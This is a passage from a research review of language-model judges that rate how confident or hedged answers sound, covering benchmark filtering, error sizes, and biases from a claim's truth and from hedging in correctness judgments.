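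This filtering makes any judge look better than it is. Suppose five people rate a sentence 20, 30, 55, 60 and 65, and the permitted range for its level is 50 to 75. The average rating is 46, but the filter removes the first two ratings and raises it to 60. A judge that scores the sentence at 62 is 16 points from the full panel's average but only two points from the benchmark.

Another, less obvious bias favors judges that are themselves language models. The permitted range comes from human ratings, but which range applies to a sentence depends on the target level of confidence for the language model that wrote it. If the target was moderate confidence and most people heard strong doubt, most of their ratings fell outside the range and the sentence dropped out. The remaining sentences are therefore largely those on which people heard the language model's target level.

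Because the filter removed most of the disagreement among readers, nobody can use the remaining ratings to test whether simulated readers disagree with each other as much as real readers do.

### Answers without any hedge

Of the 1,622 sentences that passed the filter, the models had written 988 to sound moderately confident and 428 to express low confidence. Only 64 came from the highest level, for which the models mostly wrote plain statements with no epistemic marker. Like the lists of phrases, the benchmark therefore provides little evidence about plain answers.

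Nobody rated the unhedged sentence about Luce and Graham above 85. This may have been because the instructions Tao and colleagues gave the workers included an example that began with "There's no doubt" and had a score of 100. Compared with that example, a plain statement could sound a little less sure. The prompt Gani and colleagues gave their judge has no such example and assigns the top score to a plain answer.

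So people may hear a plain statement as somewhat less than certain, or these raters may have reserved the top of the scale for the emphatic wording in their instructions. To find out, researchers would need ratings of many plain answers from some people who had seen the emphatic example and others who had not. Until then, much less human evidence supports a judge's score for an unhedged answer than its score for "probably".

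### How large the errors are

Tao and colleagues used the benchmark to compare OpenAI models as judges, with both the decisiveness prompt and their own one-line prompt about tone. They also trained a small model. The last column of the table gives root mean squared errors, which are typical errors in points out of 100.

| Scorer | Prompt or training | Squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
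| GPT-5-mini | Decisiveness prompt | 385 | 19.6 |
| GPT-5 | Decisiveness prompt | 278 | 16.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | One-line prompt | 352 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5-nano | One-line prompt | 300 | 17.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | One-line prompt | 192 | 13.9 |
| GPT-5 | One-line prompt | 183 | 13.5 |
| Small trained model | Sentences with the levels intended by their authors | 85 | 9.2 |
| Small trained model | Human ratings | 51 | 7.1 |

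The short prompt did better than the long one for both models that tried both, and it cost about a sixth as much. But refusals could account for much of the difference in error, because the decisiveness prompt and the workers' instructions put them at opposite ends of the scale. The benchmark contains 11 sentences from the level at which the models had to decline to answer. If GPT-5 scored all 11 at 1.0 and people scored them at 0, these sentences alone would add 68 to its mean squared error, and the whole gap between its two results is 95. With the refusals removed, the typical error for the long prompt could be as low as 14.6 points, about a point worse than for the short one.

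An error of 13 or 14 points is still considerable for a single answer, about half the distance between "I believe" and "It might have been" in the workers' instructions. Because of the filter, errors against an ordinary panel of readers would probably be larger.

### Small trained scorers

The most accurate scorer in the table is also by far the smallest. Tao and colleagues built it by adding one layer to DistilRoBERTa, a compact model that converts text into numbers. The added layer turns those numbers into a confidence score. The scorer runs on an ordinary local machine and scores the answers to SimpleQA in about a second, while GPT-5 took more than ten minutes.

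However, the comparison favors the trained model. Its human training data were sentences from the same project that had received fewer than three valid ratings. None of them appear in the test, but they come from the same four authors, answer the same 200 questions, and were rated by the same pool of workers, with the same filter applied. The small model could learn from them that these workers rate refusals 0 and rarely rate a plain statement 100. The prompted judges had no information about either habit. A fairer test would give GPT-5 the same examples the workers saw, or a few dozen of their ratings.

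A scorer trained on one kind of text may fail on another. Ghafouri and colleagues checked for this by training scorers on four of their five sources and testing them on the fifth. They measured the squared error after standardizing the scores, which removes differences in the range each scorer uses. If the standardized human and model scores have the same mean and spread, the error equals 2(1 − r), where r is their correlation. A perfect scorer then gets 0, one with a correlation of 0.5 gets 1, and one unrelated to people's ratings gets 2. The published errors do not all follow this formula exactly, so it is only a rough guide.

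By this measure, the smaller models transferred badly. A version of Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters had an average error of 1.98 on the source it had not seen, about what unrelated scores would give, and one with three billion had 1.75. The 11-billion version averaged 0.87, compared with 1.08 for the trained GPT-4o and 1.26 for GPT-4o with only a prompt. An older scorer built for scientific writing had an error of 0.83 on scientific findings but between 1.56 and 2.31 on the other four sources.

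DistilRoBERTa is far smaller than any of these Llama models and may well be a good choice for short factual answers that resemble its training sentences. For essays, legal advice or chains of reasoning, a researcher would need new human ratings before relying on it.

Standardizing has a drawback of its own: like a correlation, a standardized error can't detect a constant bias.

### Which model makes the best judge

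Liu and colleagues also used the 800 texts to choose the judge for *MetaFaith*. Gemini-2.0-Flash did best, with a correlation of 0.680. Its standardized error was 0.635, compared with roughly 0.72 for GPT-4o after training on the coders' ratings, so a well-prompted model did at least as well as a trained one. As with the short answers, they chose the judge and reported its result on the same texts. This can't have inflated the correlation by much, because with 800 texts, chance moves a correlation of this size by only about 0.04 in either direction.

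Liu and Cohan later compared eight models on the same texts with the *MetaFaith* prompt. They ran each model at three temperatures and reported the best result.

| Judge | Pearson's correlation | Spearman's correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 0.680 | 0.663 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 0.649 | 0.528 |
| GPT-4o | 0.639 | 0.620 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.617 | 0.578 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.617 | 0.475 |
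| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 0.599 | 0.544 |
| GPT-5 | 0.554 | 0.534 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.514 | 0.544 |

Newer models were not better than older ones. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o, and Gemini-3-Flash did worse than Gemini-2.0-Flash, especially at putting the texts in the right order. Models with high correlations could still have large errors. GPT-4o had the third-highest Pearson correlation in the table but the largest standardized error, 1.78.

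Liu and Cohan do not explain the ranking. One likely reason is that Liu and colleagues had picked the prompt because it worked well with Gemini-2.0-Flash, and it may have suited the other models less. However, Liu and Cohan tried other prompts for each model and found that these made little difference. Stronger models may also respond more to the substance of an argument, or apply a consistent standard of assertiveness that differs from that of the 14 coders. But on the short answers of Tao and colleagues, GPT-5 was clearly more accurate than GPT-4o-mini with the same one-line prompt. General ability seems to help in some settings, but researchers can't assume that a model that is strong on other tasks will judge tone well.

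How good 0.680 is depends on the coders' noise ceiling, which is hard to estimate. The coders' average correlation of 0.70 with the mean rating overstates their agreement, because the mean includes each coder's own ratings. If all 14 coders rated every text, a correlation of 0.70 implies a ceiling of about 0.96, and the best judge, Gemini-2.0-Flash, is well below it. If only three coders rated each text, the ceiling is about 0.70, and Gemini-2.0-Flash has almost reached it. In that case, the comparison could hardly show that a newer model was better. Both calculations assume that the coders were equally reliable and made independent errors.

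### Two human scales in one prompt

The version of the prompt that Gani and colleagues print contains a conflict that may limit every judge's performance. It asks the judge to rate assertiveness and gives 11 worked examples with scores. One example says that a man "was probably born" in Épinal, France, and scores 0.689. Another says that certain biological losses "are likely to play key roles" in evolution, and scores only 0.267. In Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey, people gave "probably" and "likely" the same median probability, 70%.

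The two scores apparently come from different kinds of human data. The value for "probably" matches that survey's average for the phrase. The value for the biological claim looks like a coder panel's rating from the set of 800 texts, since the claim resembles the scientific findings in that set. If so, people who estimate a probability put "likely" well above the middle of the scale, while people who rate the assertiveness of a whole sentence can put one containing "likely" near the bottom. A judge that learns from both examples has to guess which scale applies to each new text.

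The examples in the prompt also include some of the answers. They give scores for "little chance", "we doubt", "probably" and "about even", and the instructions rank several other phrases. Testing the judge on short answers that contain phrases from the same survey therefore partly measures how well it follows the prompt. Including this guidance is a reasonable way to build a judge, but the test then reveals little about how the judge would treat a hedge that the prompt doesn't cover.

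### Why results from the two datasets are not comparable

*MetaFaith* and its successors cite the 800 long texts. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* instead uses the short answers from Tao and colleagues to validate its judge. The judge is an ensemble of three small open models, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each model scores an answer three times, and the researchers fit a curve to the nine scores to represent the range of confidence that different readers would perceive.

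Correlations from the two datasets can't be compared directly. The short answers usually contain one or two obvious hedges, and the filter has removed most of the cases on which people disagreed with each other or with the model that wrote the sentence. The long texts include sarcastic newspaper comments and arguments several paragraphs long. Length and content alone can make a large difference, as they did for Gani and colleagues' judge. An ensemble also has an advantage because averaging nine scores partly cancels random errors. On the other hand, nearly nine in ten of the short answers fall into two neighboring levels of confidence, and this restricted range tends to lower their correlation.

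So a high correlation for this ensemble on the short answers would not mean that three small models judge better than Gemini-2.0-Flash. Comparing them would require running both on the same texts. Because of the filter, even a perfect result would validate only the center of the fitted curve, not its width, which is meant to represent disagreement among readers.

### When a judge disappears

By June 2026, when Gani and colleagues carried out their study of reasoning models, Google was withdrawing Gemini-2.0-Flash, the judge with the best result on the long texts. To find a replacement, the researchers repeated the earlier checks with two newer models. They also tested whether they could save money by sending the judge 20 texts per request instead of one. The table gives Pearson correlations with human ratings.

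| Judge | Texts per request | Long texts | Short hedged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 1 | 0.617 | 0.872 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 20 | 0.629 | 0.884 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 1 | 0.599 | 0.436 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 20 | 0.494 | 0.827 |

The number of texts per request hardly mattered for the larger model, which Gani and colleagues chose to use with 20 texts per request. Flash-Lite's correlation on short answers nearly doubled when it saw 20 at once, perhaps because it could compare them with each other, while its correlation on long texts fell. Validating Flash-Lite on single texts would therefore have underestimated its correlation on batches of short answers and overestimated it on batches of long texts. Researchers have to validate the exact set-up they will use, including details as minor as the number of texts per request.

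The results for single long texts are identical to those Liu and Cohan report for the same two models, and the two studies share authors. The two sets of results should probably count as one measurement rather than a replication.

Gani and colleagues also report errors on the original scale from 0 to 1. The judge they chose had a typical error of about 0.19 on long texts and 0.14 on short answers. Unlike the standardized figures, these would reflect a tendency to score everything too high, but they don't separate that bias from random error.

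A new judge can correlate well with human ratings and still give scores that are not interchangeable with the old judge's. Suppose Gemini-2.0-Flash scores a certain kind of answer at 0.75 on average, Gemini-2.5-Flash scores it at 0.85, and both put the answers in the same order. Their correlations with people would be equal, but a model evaluated by the newer judge would seem more overconfident than one evaluated by the older judge, only because the judge changed. Researchers who want to compare results across such a change should score the same texts with both judges while both are available. Judges with openly available weights, such as the 11-billion-parameter Llama scorer, avoid the problem because researchers can keep a copy.

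The replacement was possible only because human ratings of the 800 texts already existed. Those texts are arguments, comments and scientific findings, and the short-answer check uses factual sentences with a hedge inserted. But neither check includes human ratings of individual steps in a model's reasoning, which Gani and colleagues used their judge to score. A typical hesitation in those steps is a decision to go back and try another approach.

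## Experiments that separate the wording of an answer from its truth

A judge of how confident an answer sounds should give the same score to "It is probable that New York is known as the Big Apple" and "It is probable that New York is known as the Big Orange". The second claim is false, but both sentences sound equally confident. If a judge scores them differently, its scores reflect its own view of the facts as well as the wording.

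Most comparisons with people so far would not reveal whether a model judge rates false claims as sounding less confident. The surveys of probability words mostly use bare phrases or statements that nobody can check. In the short-answer benchmark of Tao and colleagues, models wrote every sentence from the correct answer, so a judge with this bias would score no worse. Researchers need to change the truth of a claim and leave the wording alone to detect the bias.

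### The same phrase with true and false claims

Belem and colleagues tested the effect of truth alongside their baseline study of unverifiable statements. From each of 30 easy trivia questions they wrote a true statement and a false one, such as "water's chemical formula is H2O" and "carbon monoxide's chemical formula is H2O". They put the 60 statements into the same sentence frame, with the same 14 phrases, from the baseline study. They again asked how probable the speaker thought each statement was, so its truth should have made no difference.

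Whether a statement was true affected the models' numbers, and the models could mostly tell true statements from false ones. In a separate check, GPT-4 correctly classified all 30 true statements and 28 of the 30 false ones. The table shows how many points lower, out of 100, the models' numbers were for false statements than for true ones.

| Test | Models | Gap between true and false |
|---|---|---|
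| 60 trivia statements, most probable answer | Average of the six best models | 7.0 |
| The same, for "possible" only | Same six models | 49.5 |
| 400 science statements, most probable answer | All models with a significant gap | 5.87 to 17.26 |
| 60 trivia statements, random sampling | GPT-4o | 11.4 |
| | GPT-4 | 11.7 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 27.9 |

The science statements came from grade-school exam questions, half of them true and half false. Only Gemma (2B), one of the two models that had done badly on the baseline, showed no significant gap between its ratings of true and false statements. Llama 3 (70B), which had been among the best on the baseline, showed the largest gap. A model can therefore agree well with people on neutral statements and still let a statement's truth affect its ratings.

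The average of 7.0 is probably too low to describe a typical model. If it covers all 14 phrases equally, "possible" alone accounts for half of it, and the other 13 phrases average less than four points. Yet the gaps on the science statements reach 17 points, and Belem and colleagues describe these as smaller than the original gaps. The exact size of the gap is uncertain, but its direction is the same in almost every model they tried.

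"Possible" probably stands out because people disagree so much about its meaning, and a model that must give one number apparently bases it on whether the statement is true. Other vague hedges, such as "might" and "could", may have the same problem, but the study did not include them.

A separate group of 89 people answered the same questions about the trivia statements. Belem and colleagues chart the human gap between true and false statements without giving a number, and describe the models' gap as much larger. As a rough comparison, scores for agreement with the baseline crowd were 4.3 points lower on trivia than on unverifiable statements for the ten models on average, and 0.9 points lower for people.

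A judge may need to show an even smaller gap than the small one people showed. The participants probably knew most of the answers, since the questions came from the easiest level of a trivia set. People who ask a chatbot a question usually don't know the answer, so the truth should influence a judge that represents them less than it influenced the participants.

An average error can hide the whole effect, because numbers that are too high for true statements and too low for false ones cancel out. Something similar may have happened with GPT-4, whose average answers were closer to the human averages for the trivia statements (3.8 points apart) than for the unverifiable ones (4.6), even though it gave lower numbers to false statements.

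The effect may extend beyond numerical ratings. Belem and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write headlines for two short passages with the same structure, in which scientists "believe that it is probable" that something is true. The headline began "Scientists Conclude" when the claim was that human activity is the main driver of climate change, and "Study Suggests Possible Link" when it was that early vaccination increases the chances of autism. ChatGPT may have been avoiding medical misinformation, which is reasonable for an assistant, but a model that did the same when rating tone would give wrong scores.

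All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and I found no test of the effect on models from 2025 or 2026. Petridis and colleagues tested 19 models, including several recent ones, but they left out speakers and statements to isolate the meaning of the words, so their results can't show whether newer models have the same bias. Researchers who use a current model as a judge would have to test it for this bias themselves.

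### Why confident falsehoods matter most

Researchers measure perceived confidence largely to find answers that sound more confident than they should, and many of those answers are false. If a judge gives a claim a lower score because it detects that the claim is false, its scores understate the overconfidence of these answers.

Suppose a chatbot gives a false answer that people rate 0.9 for how confident it sounds, while the chatbot's intrinsic confidence is only 0.5. The faithfulness score should be 0.6. If a judge model rates the wording only 0.8 because the answer is false, the score rises to 0.7, which hides a quarter of the gap between wording and confidence. If the chatbot's intrinsic confidence had been 0.9, the same rating would have lowered the score from a perfect 1 to 0.9.

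The bias is more serious when researchers ask whether confident wording predicts correct answers. The study of 80 models by Tao, Dong and colleagues, for example, measured how often a correct answer sounds more confident than a wrong one. Suppose people find a chatbot's correct and wrong answers equally confident on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points in each group. The right result is then 50%. If a judge subtracts d points from every wrong answer and the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the result becomes

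Φ( d / (s·√2) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With d = 7 and s = 15, this is 63%. The chatbot's wording would seem to carry useful information about its accuracy, when all of that information came from the judge.

This bias also distorts comparisons between chatbots. Suppose a judge scores true answers seven points higher than false ones with the same wording. If two chatbots use identical wording but one is right 90% of the time and the other 40%, the judge will score the less accurate one 3.5 points lower on average. The size of the bias also depends on which judge scores which chatbot, because a judge that shares a chatbot's misconception treats the false answer as a true one.

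It is uncertain how far these examples apply to plain, unhedged falsehoods, because every sentence in the experiment contained an uncertainty phrase. The closest evidence comes from "almost certain", the strongest of the 14 phrases. In the baseline study, 60.6% of people's answers to this phrase were the same number, so a model that always gave that number would score 60.6 for agreement. GPT-4 and Mixtral 8x22B, an open model from the French company Mistral, scored exactly 60.6 on the trivia statements, which means they gave this number every time, whether the statement was true or false. Llama 3 (70B) scored about 60 on the unverifiable statements but only 35.2 on the trivia statements. Some models may therefore have no bias when the wording is strong, while others have a large one.

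The decisiveness prompt may also make the problem worse because it doesn't name anyone whose view the judge could report instead of its own. Belem and colleagues asked for a named speaker's view.

### Hedged answers and judges of correctness

The reverse error occurs when a claim's wording affects a model's decision about whether the claim is true. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Kümpel and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 open models false claims in 19 types of wording, then asked them about the facts. "The capital of France might be London" and "My brother believes the capital of France is London" were among the less persuasive types, while commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" were among the more persuasive. The models were not acting as judges, but the experiment shows that wording can influence what a model accepts as true.

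The main evidence on judges comes from EMBER, a benchmark that Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* It contains 2,000 answers to factual questions, which the judge marks as correct or incorrect using a reference answer. It also contains 823 pairs of responses to instructions, and the judge chooses the correct response in each pair.

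Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o add epistemic markers to the texts, using the 20 expressions of certainty and 20 expressions of doubt that are most common in language models' output. People then checked that the results read naturally. Since the facts stayed the same, the verdicts should have too. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on 1,000 answers by GPT-4, of which 844 were right and 156 wrong.

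| Judge | Right answers, no marker | Right, emphatic | Right, hedged | Wrong answers, no marker | Wrong, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 95.0 | 90.1 | 47.8 | 46.8 | 87.2 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 94.8 | 94.4 | 91.8 | 67.9 | 76.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6 | 77.9 | 77.4 | 85.3 | 89.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5 | 86.5 | 88.5 | 91.7 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 91.2 | 73.7 | 82.1 | 88.6 |

When correct answers contained a hedge, Llama 3 (8B) rejected more than half of them, and GPT-4o's accuracy on them fell by 19 points. Both judges were more accurate on wrong answers that contained a hedge, but only because they rejected more answers, whether right or wrong.

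GPT-4 Turbo probably penalised hedges like the other judges, although Lee and colleagues describe it as an exception that tended to favour answers with markers. Their table seems to have swapped this judge's results for right and wrong answers. It lists 0.5% of GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts on the 156 wrong answers as changing in one direction, but a single changed verdict would be 0.64%. A figure of 0.5% is possible with the 844 right answers. If the results were swapped, the fall on right answers was from 91.7% to 88.5%.

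A judge like GPT-4o can make hedges look more informative than they are. The hedged and unhedged versions in EMBER are equally accurate, at 84.4%. At the rates in the table, GPT-4o would mark 81% of the unhedged versions as correct but only 64% of the hedged ones. A researcher relying on GPT-4o would conclude that the hedges signaled likely errors, even though they were added to right and wrong answers alike.

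This bias adds to the one in judges of tone. Suppose a study uses one model to score how confident answers sound and another to mark them right or wrong. The first model gives false answers lower confidence scores because they are false, and the second marks hedged answers wrong because they are hedged. Both errors make the link between sounding sure and being right look stronger.

### Pairs of answers

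Lee and colleagues showed the judge each pair of responses in both orders and averaged the results, since judges often favour a response because of its position. The table shows how often three of the five judges chose the correct response.

| Correct response | Wrong response | Llama 3 (8B) | Llama 3 (70B) | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marker | Hedged | 94.1 | 95.5 | 96.2 |
| No marker | No marker | 77.0 | 88.5 | 93.3 |
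| Hedged | Emphatic | 52.2 | 75.8 | 90.3 |
| Hedged | No marker | 46.8 | 72.0 | 88.3 |

When the correct response was hedged and the wrong one was plain, Llama 3 (8B) chose the correct one less than half the time. Confidence alone doesn't explain the judges' choices, because a hedged correct response lost more often to a plain wrong one than to a wrong one with an emphatic phrase such as "with a high degree of certainty". The judges preferred answers with no marker, and they penalized hedges more than emphasis.

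In a further test, Llama 3 (70B) compared responses by GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. It chose GPT-4o's 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% after Lee and colleagues added hedges to them. In this test, both responses could be correct, or neither. If both are correct, choosing the unhedged one is not necessarily a mistake, and people might well do the same. The test shows that hedging can reverse a ranking of models, but without human choices for the same pairs, we can't tell whether the new ranking differs from people's preferences.

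### Do people penalise hedges too?

Lee and colleagues compared model judges with people on the factual questions. Nine annotators marked 100 answers, three people to each version. The annotators agreed with the benchmark's labels 87.3% of the time for answers with no marker, 87.3% for emphatic answers and 87.0% for hedged ones. Lee and colleagues conclude that people judge by correctness and ignore the markers.

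The comparison with people is convincing for the most biased judges. Across all 1,000 answers in the first table, right and wrong, hedging lowers GPT-4o's accuracy by about 15 points and Llama 3 (8B)'s by more than 30. People's accuracy drops by 0.3 points, which is clearly less, even with the margin of error of roughly five points that comes from having 300 judgments per version.

The comparison is inconclusive for Llama 3 (70B), whose overall accuracy falls by only 1.2 points, well within that margin. Overall accuracy is also an insensitive measure here, because someone suspicious of hedges will reject more answers, both right and wrong, and the two effects on accuracy partly cancel. A better test would report people's verdicts on right and wrong answers separately, as the study does for the judges.

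The people judging the answers also had a reference answer, so they could compare two names and skip the hedge. Ordinary users have no reference answer, so the result does not show that readers in general ignore hedges. It does support using people as a standard for marking correctness.

### A penalty that came from faulty templates

Adding a hedge can change what an answer seems to say as well as its tone. One hedged answer in EMBER begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a judge could mistake for a refusal. Any penalty for that answer is partly due to the specific phrase, and other hedges might lower the score much less.

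*Confidence as a Tie-Breaker* (Datta and Baitalik, 2026) introduces PolyJudge-Uncertain, a benchmark of 5,120 short factual answers in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. It balances right and wrong answers, and assertive and hedged ones. A small pilot, in which the judge marked one answer at a time, suggested a large penalty for hedged answers.

Datta and Baitalik then repaired the templates used to generate the sentences in the different languages and added quality checks, and the penalty almost disappeared. In the final version, the GPT-4o-mini judge marked 99.8% of the single answers correctly, with no meaningful difference between assertive and hedged ones. Datta and Baitalik warn that translation, spelling in another script and punctuation can all accidentally change a sentence's meaning, so what looks like a bias in the judge may come from unnatural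 sentences in the benchmark.

This doesn't refute the results from EMBER, which used longer answers, more varied hedges and different judges. The items in PolyJudge-Uncertain may also have been too easy for a hedge to matter, since accuracy was 99.8%. A judge is more likely to rely on tone when it has trouble deciding whether an answer matches the reference. But the pilot shows that researchers need to read the hedged sentences before they blame the judge, especially in languages they don't speak well.

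One effect remained after the repairs. When GPT-4o-mini had to choose between two correct answers that differed only in style, it chose the assertive one in 1,276 of 1,280 pairs. Datta and Baitalik conclude that assertiveness acts as a tie-breaker, and that the judge's main failing is overvaluing assertiveness rather than rejecting true answers that are hedged.

Choosing the assertive answer in 1,276 of 1,280 cases shows that the judge's preference is consistent, but not that it is strong. If a judge would score the assertive answer 9.1 out of 10 and the hedged one 9.0, it will choose the assertive answer every time. Datta and Baitalik also point out that a short assertive answer looks more like the reference answer, so the judge may be rewarding the format. They tested one judge with one prompt and collected no human choices. People might also prefer the assertive version of a correct answer,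 in which case the judge would represent them well.

Even a weak preference for assertive wording can affect chatbot evaluations when answers are equally accurate. Strong chatbots often both answer a factual question correctly, and the more assertive one will then win most of the comparisons. Developers who train a model on such comparisons would reward it for dropping hedges, including warranted ones.

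### Varying truth and wording together

All three benchmarks already use a crossed design, which varies both truth and wording. But judges in Belem and colleagues' benchmark assessed only the speaker's confidence, while those in EMBER and PolyJudge-Uncertain assessed only correctness or which answer was better, so no judge answered both kinds of question about the same texts. A fuller test would write each of a set of facts in four versions (plain true, plain false, hedged true and hedged false) and collect human ratings of tone for all four.

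The table shows invented tone scores for such a test, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Plain, true | Plain, false | Hedged, true | Hedged, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 85 | 84 | 55 | 54 |
| Judge A | 90 | 89 | 52 | 51 |
| Judge B | 86 | 72 | 58 | 52 |

Judge B is closer to people than Judge A on true answers, so a benchmark made up entirely of correct answers, like the short answers of Tao and colleagues, would favour Judge B. Judge A is closer on the false answers, because it overrates the plain falsehoods by five points while Judge B underrates them by 12.

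Two numbers summarise the problem. With PT, PF, HT and HF for the four columns from left to right, they are

truth effect = ½ × [(PT − PF) + (HT − HF)]

interaction = (PT − PF) − (HT − HF)

The truth effect is 1 and the interaction is 0 for both people and Judge A, compared with 10 and 8 for Judge B. The positive interaction means that Judge B rates false sentences lower than true ones by a wider margin when the wording is plain, which is the worst case for a study of overconfidence. An experiment with only hedged sentences would have found a six-point gap between true and false sentences and missed the 14-point gap for plain ones.

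Researchers should compare a model's truth effect with people's, which may not be exactly zero. Judge A's errors are easier to correct because they depend only on the wording, so researchers can measure them using human ratings of true answers. Correcting Judge B's errors would require knowing which answers it treats as false.

A few additions would make the results easier to interpret. Including statements that nobody can verify would show whether a judge lowers its scores for false claims, raises them for true ones, or does both. Researchers should also ask the judge separately whether it believes each statement, as Belem and colleagues did, because a falsehood that it accepts as true can't reveal the bias. Asking the same judge to mark the answers right or wrong would show whether hedges also affect its verdicts.

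The test does not need to be large, because each fact appears in all four versions and differences between facts cancel out. If the gap between a judge's scores for the true and false versions has a standard deviation of 15 points across facts, 200 facts are enough to estimate the average gap to within about two points.

Researchers can run a first test without human raters. They can take answers that a chatbot has already given, replace the key name or date in each with a wrong one of the same kind, and have the judge score both versions. Because the wording is otherwise identical, a large difference in the scores suggests that the truth of an answer is affecting how confident the judge rates it.

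## Comparisons on honesty, caution and trustworthiness

Researchers also use model judges to score how careful, evasive, honest or trustworthy an answer seems to readers. A judge that reads tone well may still score these traits poorly, because the same hedge can strike one reader as careful and another as evasive, and readers deciding whether to trust an answer also weigh what it claims. The available comparisons with people show good agreement on some of these traits and almost none on others.

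### Impressions of single answers

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared human and model ratings of five traits. Twenty-five models each answered 20 everyday prompts five times, which gave 2,500 answers. On the online platform Prolific, 151 people rated 300 of them, with about three people per answer. They used a five-point scale to say how far they agreed with one statement for each trait:

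- responsiveness: adapting to the user and engaging with the request
- deference: staying within the request and withholding judgment
- guardedness: caution and refusal
- boldness: originality, confidence and strong opinions
- verbosity: disclaimers, preambles and offers that nobody asked for

Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the answers with the same statements, but no judge rated answers from its own company's models. On single answers, the judges' combined rating correlated with the average human rating at 0.60 for guardedness but only 0.14 for deference. Contreras also reports the intraclass correlation, which is stricter because it falls when judges and people use different parts of the scale. It was 0.51 for guardedness, 0.45 for verbosity, 0.42 for responsiveness, 0.16 for boldness and 0.12 for deference.

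Boldness is the closest of the five traits to perceived confidence, so its low figure is a reason for caution. However, boldness also covers unexpected phrasing and creative risks, and people and model judges may disagree about those while agreeing about confidence.

These figures may even overstate how well the judges perform. Contreras chose the 300 answers to include low, middle and high scores from the judges. This widened the range of scores, so a random sample would probably have produced lower correlations.

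Agreement was also weak for trustworthiness. In *Beyond Belief*, a study of misinformation, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) had language models write slanted stories about elections, health, finance and other public topics. GPT-4o-mini, told to take the view of an average online reader, scored each story from 0 to 1 for how believable it would feel. Two annotators then rated 180 of the stories from 1 to 5 for how trustworthy they would feel to an average reader. GPT-4o-mini's scores had a correlation of only 0.222 with the annotators' average ratings.

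This was one small, older judge, and the two annotators were guessing how other people would react. The judge had also helped select the stories. It had accepted 120 of the 180, all with scores of at least 0.60. Most rejections came from a separate question about whether people would share the story, so many rejected stories probably had high scores too. If the judge's scores covered only a narrow range, the correlation understates how well it would do on more varied texts.

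### How much disagreement among people can explain

People disagree about traits like deference and trustworthiness, so a defender of model judges could argue that no judge would match their average rating closely. This argument can be tested with the noise ceiling, the highest correlation with that average that a judge could be expected to reach. The ceiling is the square root of the average's reliability, which Contreras estimated for each trait from answers that at least two people had rated. For guardedness, the reliability was 0.43, so the ceiling is √0.43, or about 0.66.

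| Trait | Judges and people, single answers (intraclass) | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Verbosity | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Responsiveness | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Boldness | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Deference | 0.12 | 0.45 |

The ceilings apply to ordinary correlations, which are slightly higher than the intraclass ones. For guardedness, the ordinary correlation of 0.60 is close to the ceiling. For responsiveness, the judges seem to have reached the ceiling, even though a correlation of 0.42 looks poor on its own. Disagreement among people is therefore a good explanation for the judges' limited agreement with people on these two traits, but not on boldness and deference, where the judges could have agreed with people about three times as well as they did.

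The judges also disagreed with each other, much more on deference (intraclass correlation 0.31) than on guardedness (0.82). That inconsistency alone would lower the highest correlation they could reach on deference from 0.45 to about 0.34, still more than twice the actual 0.14. In any case, inconsistency among the judges is a reason to trust them less, unlike disagreement among the raters, which is a property of the readers the judges are supposed to represent.

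Disagreement between annotators explains even less of the judge's poor result on trustworthiness. The two annotators' ratings correlated at 0.438, which limits any judge's correlation with their average to about 0.78, and this judge reached less than a third of that.

Some of the annotators' disagreement came from how they used the scale, since one gave an average rating of 3.53 and the other 2.75. When Kanaan and colleagues instead showed them 200 pairs of stories and asked which was more trustworthy, they gave the same answer for 87% of the pairs. The judge still matched them poorly. On the pairs where both annotators picked the same story, its scores predicted their choice with an AUC of 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

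### Ranking models and misreading answers

Agreement improved when Contreras averaged the scores for each model. The table shows the correlations across the 25 models, based on the same 300 answers.

| Trait | Judges and people, model averages | Approximate ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Responsiveness | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Boldness | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Verbosity | 0.53 | 0.56 |
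| Deference | 0.38 | 0.56 |

The ceilings come from splitting each model's human ratings in half and comparing the halves. They may be somewhat too low, because the halves often covered different answers, while the judges and people rated the same ones. The correlations are also uncertain because they are based on only 25 models. Their margins of error run from about 0.56 to 0.90 for guardedness and from just below zero to 0.67 for deference.

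A judge can rank models well and still rate single answers inaccurately, because averaging by model cancels random errors, just as averaging by phrase did for Liu and Cohan's judge. Suppose people rate every answer from one chatbot at 3.5 for guardedness and every answer from another at 3.0. A judge is right on average, but its errors on single answers have a standard deviation of one point. If it rates one answer from each chatbot, it will rank the two wrongly 36% of the time. With 12 answers from each, the average number per model in the human-rated sample, the error rate falls to 11%. With 100 from each, the number Contreras collected, the judge ranks them wrongly about once in 5,000 comparisons.

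Averaging doesn't remove errors that are all in the same direction. If the judge adds 0.6 points to each of the second chatbot's answers because their style resembles caution, it will tend to rank the two chatbots wrongly, and scoring more answers will make the wrong ranking more likely. The judge's scores can correlate highly with human ratings across many models and still contain an error like this for one of them.

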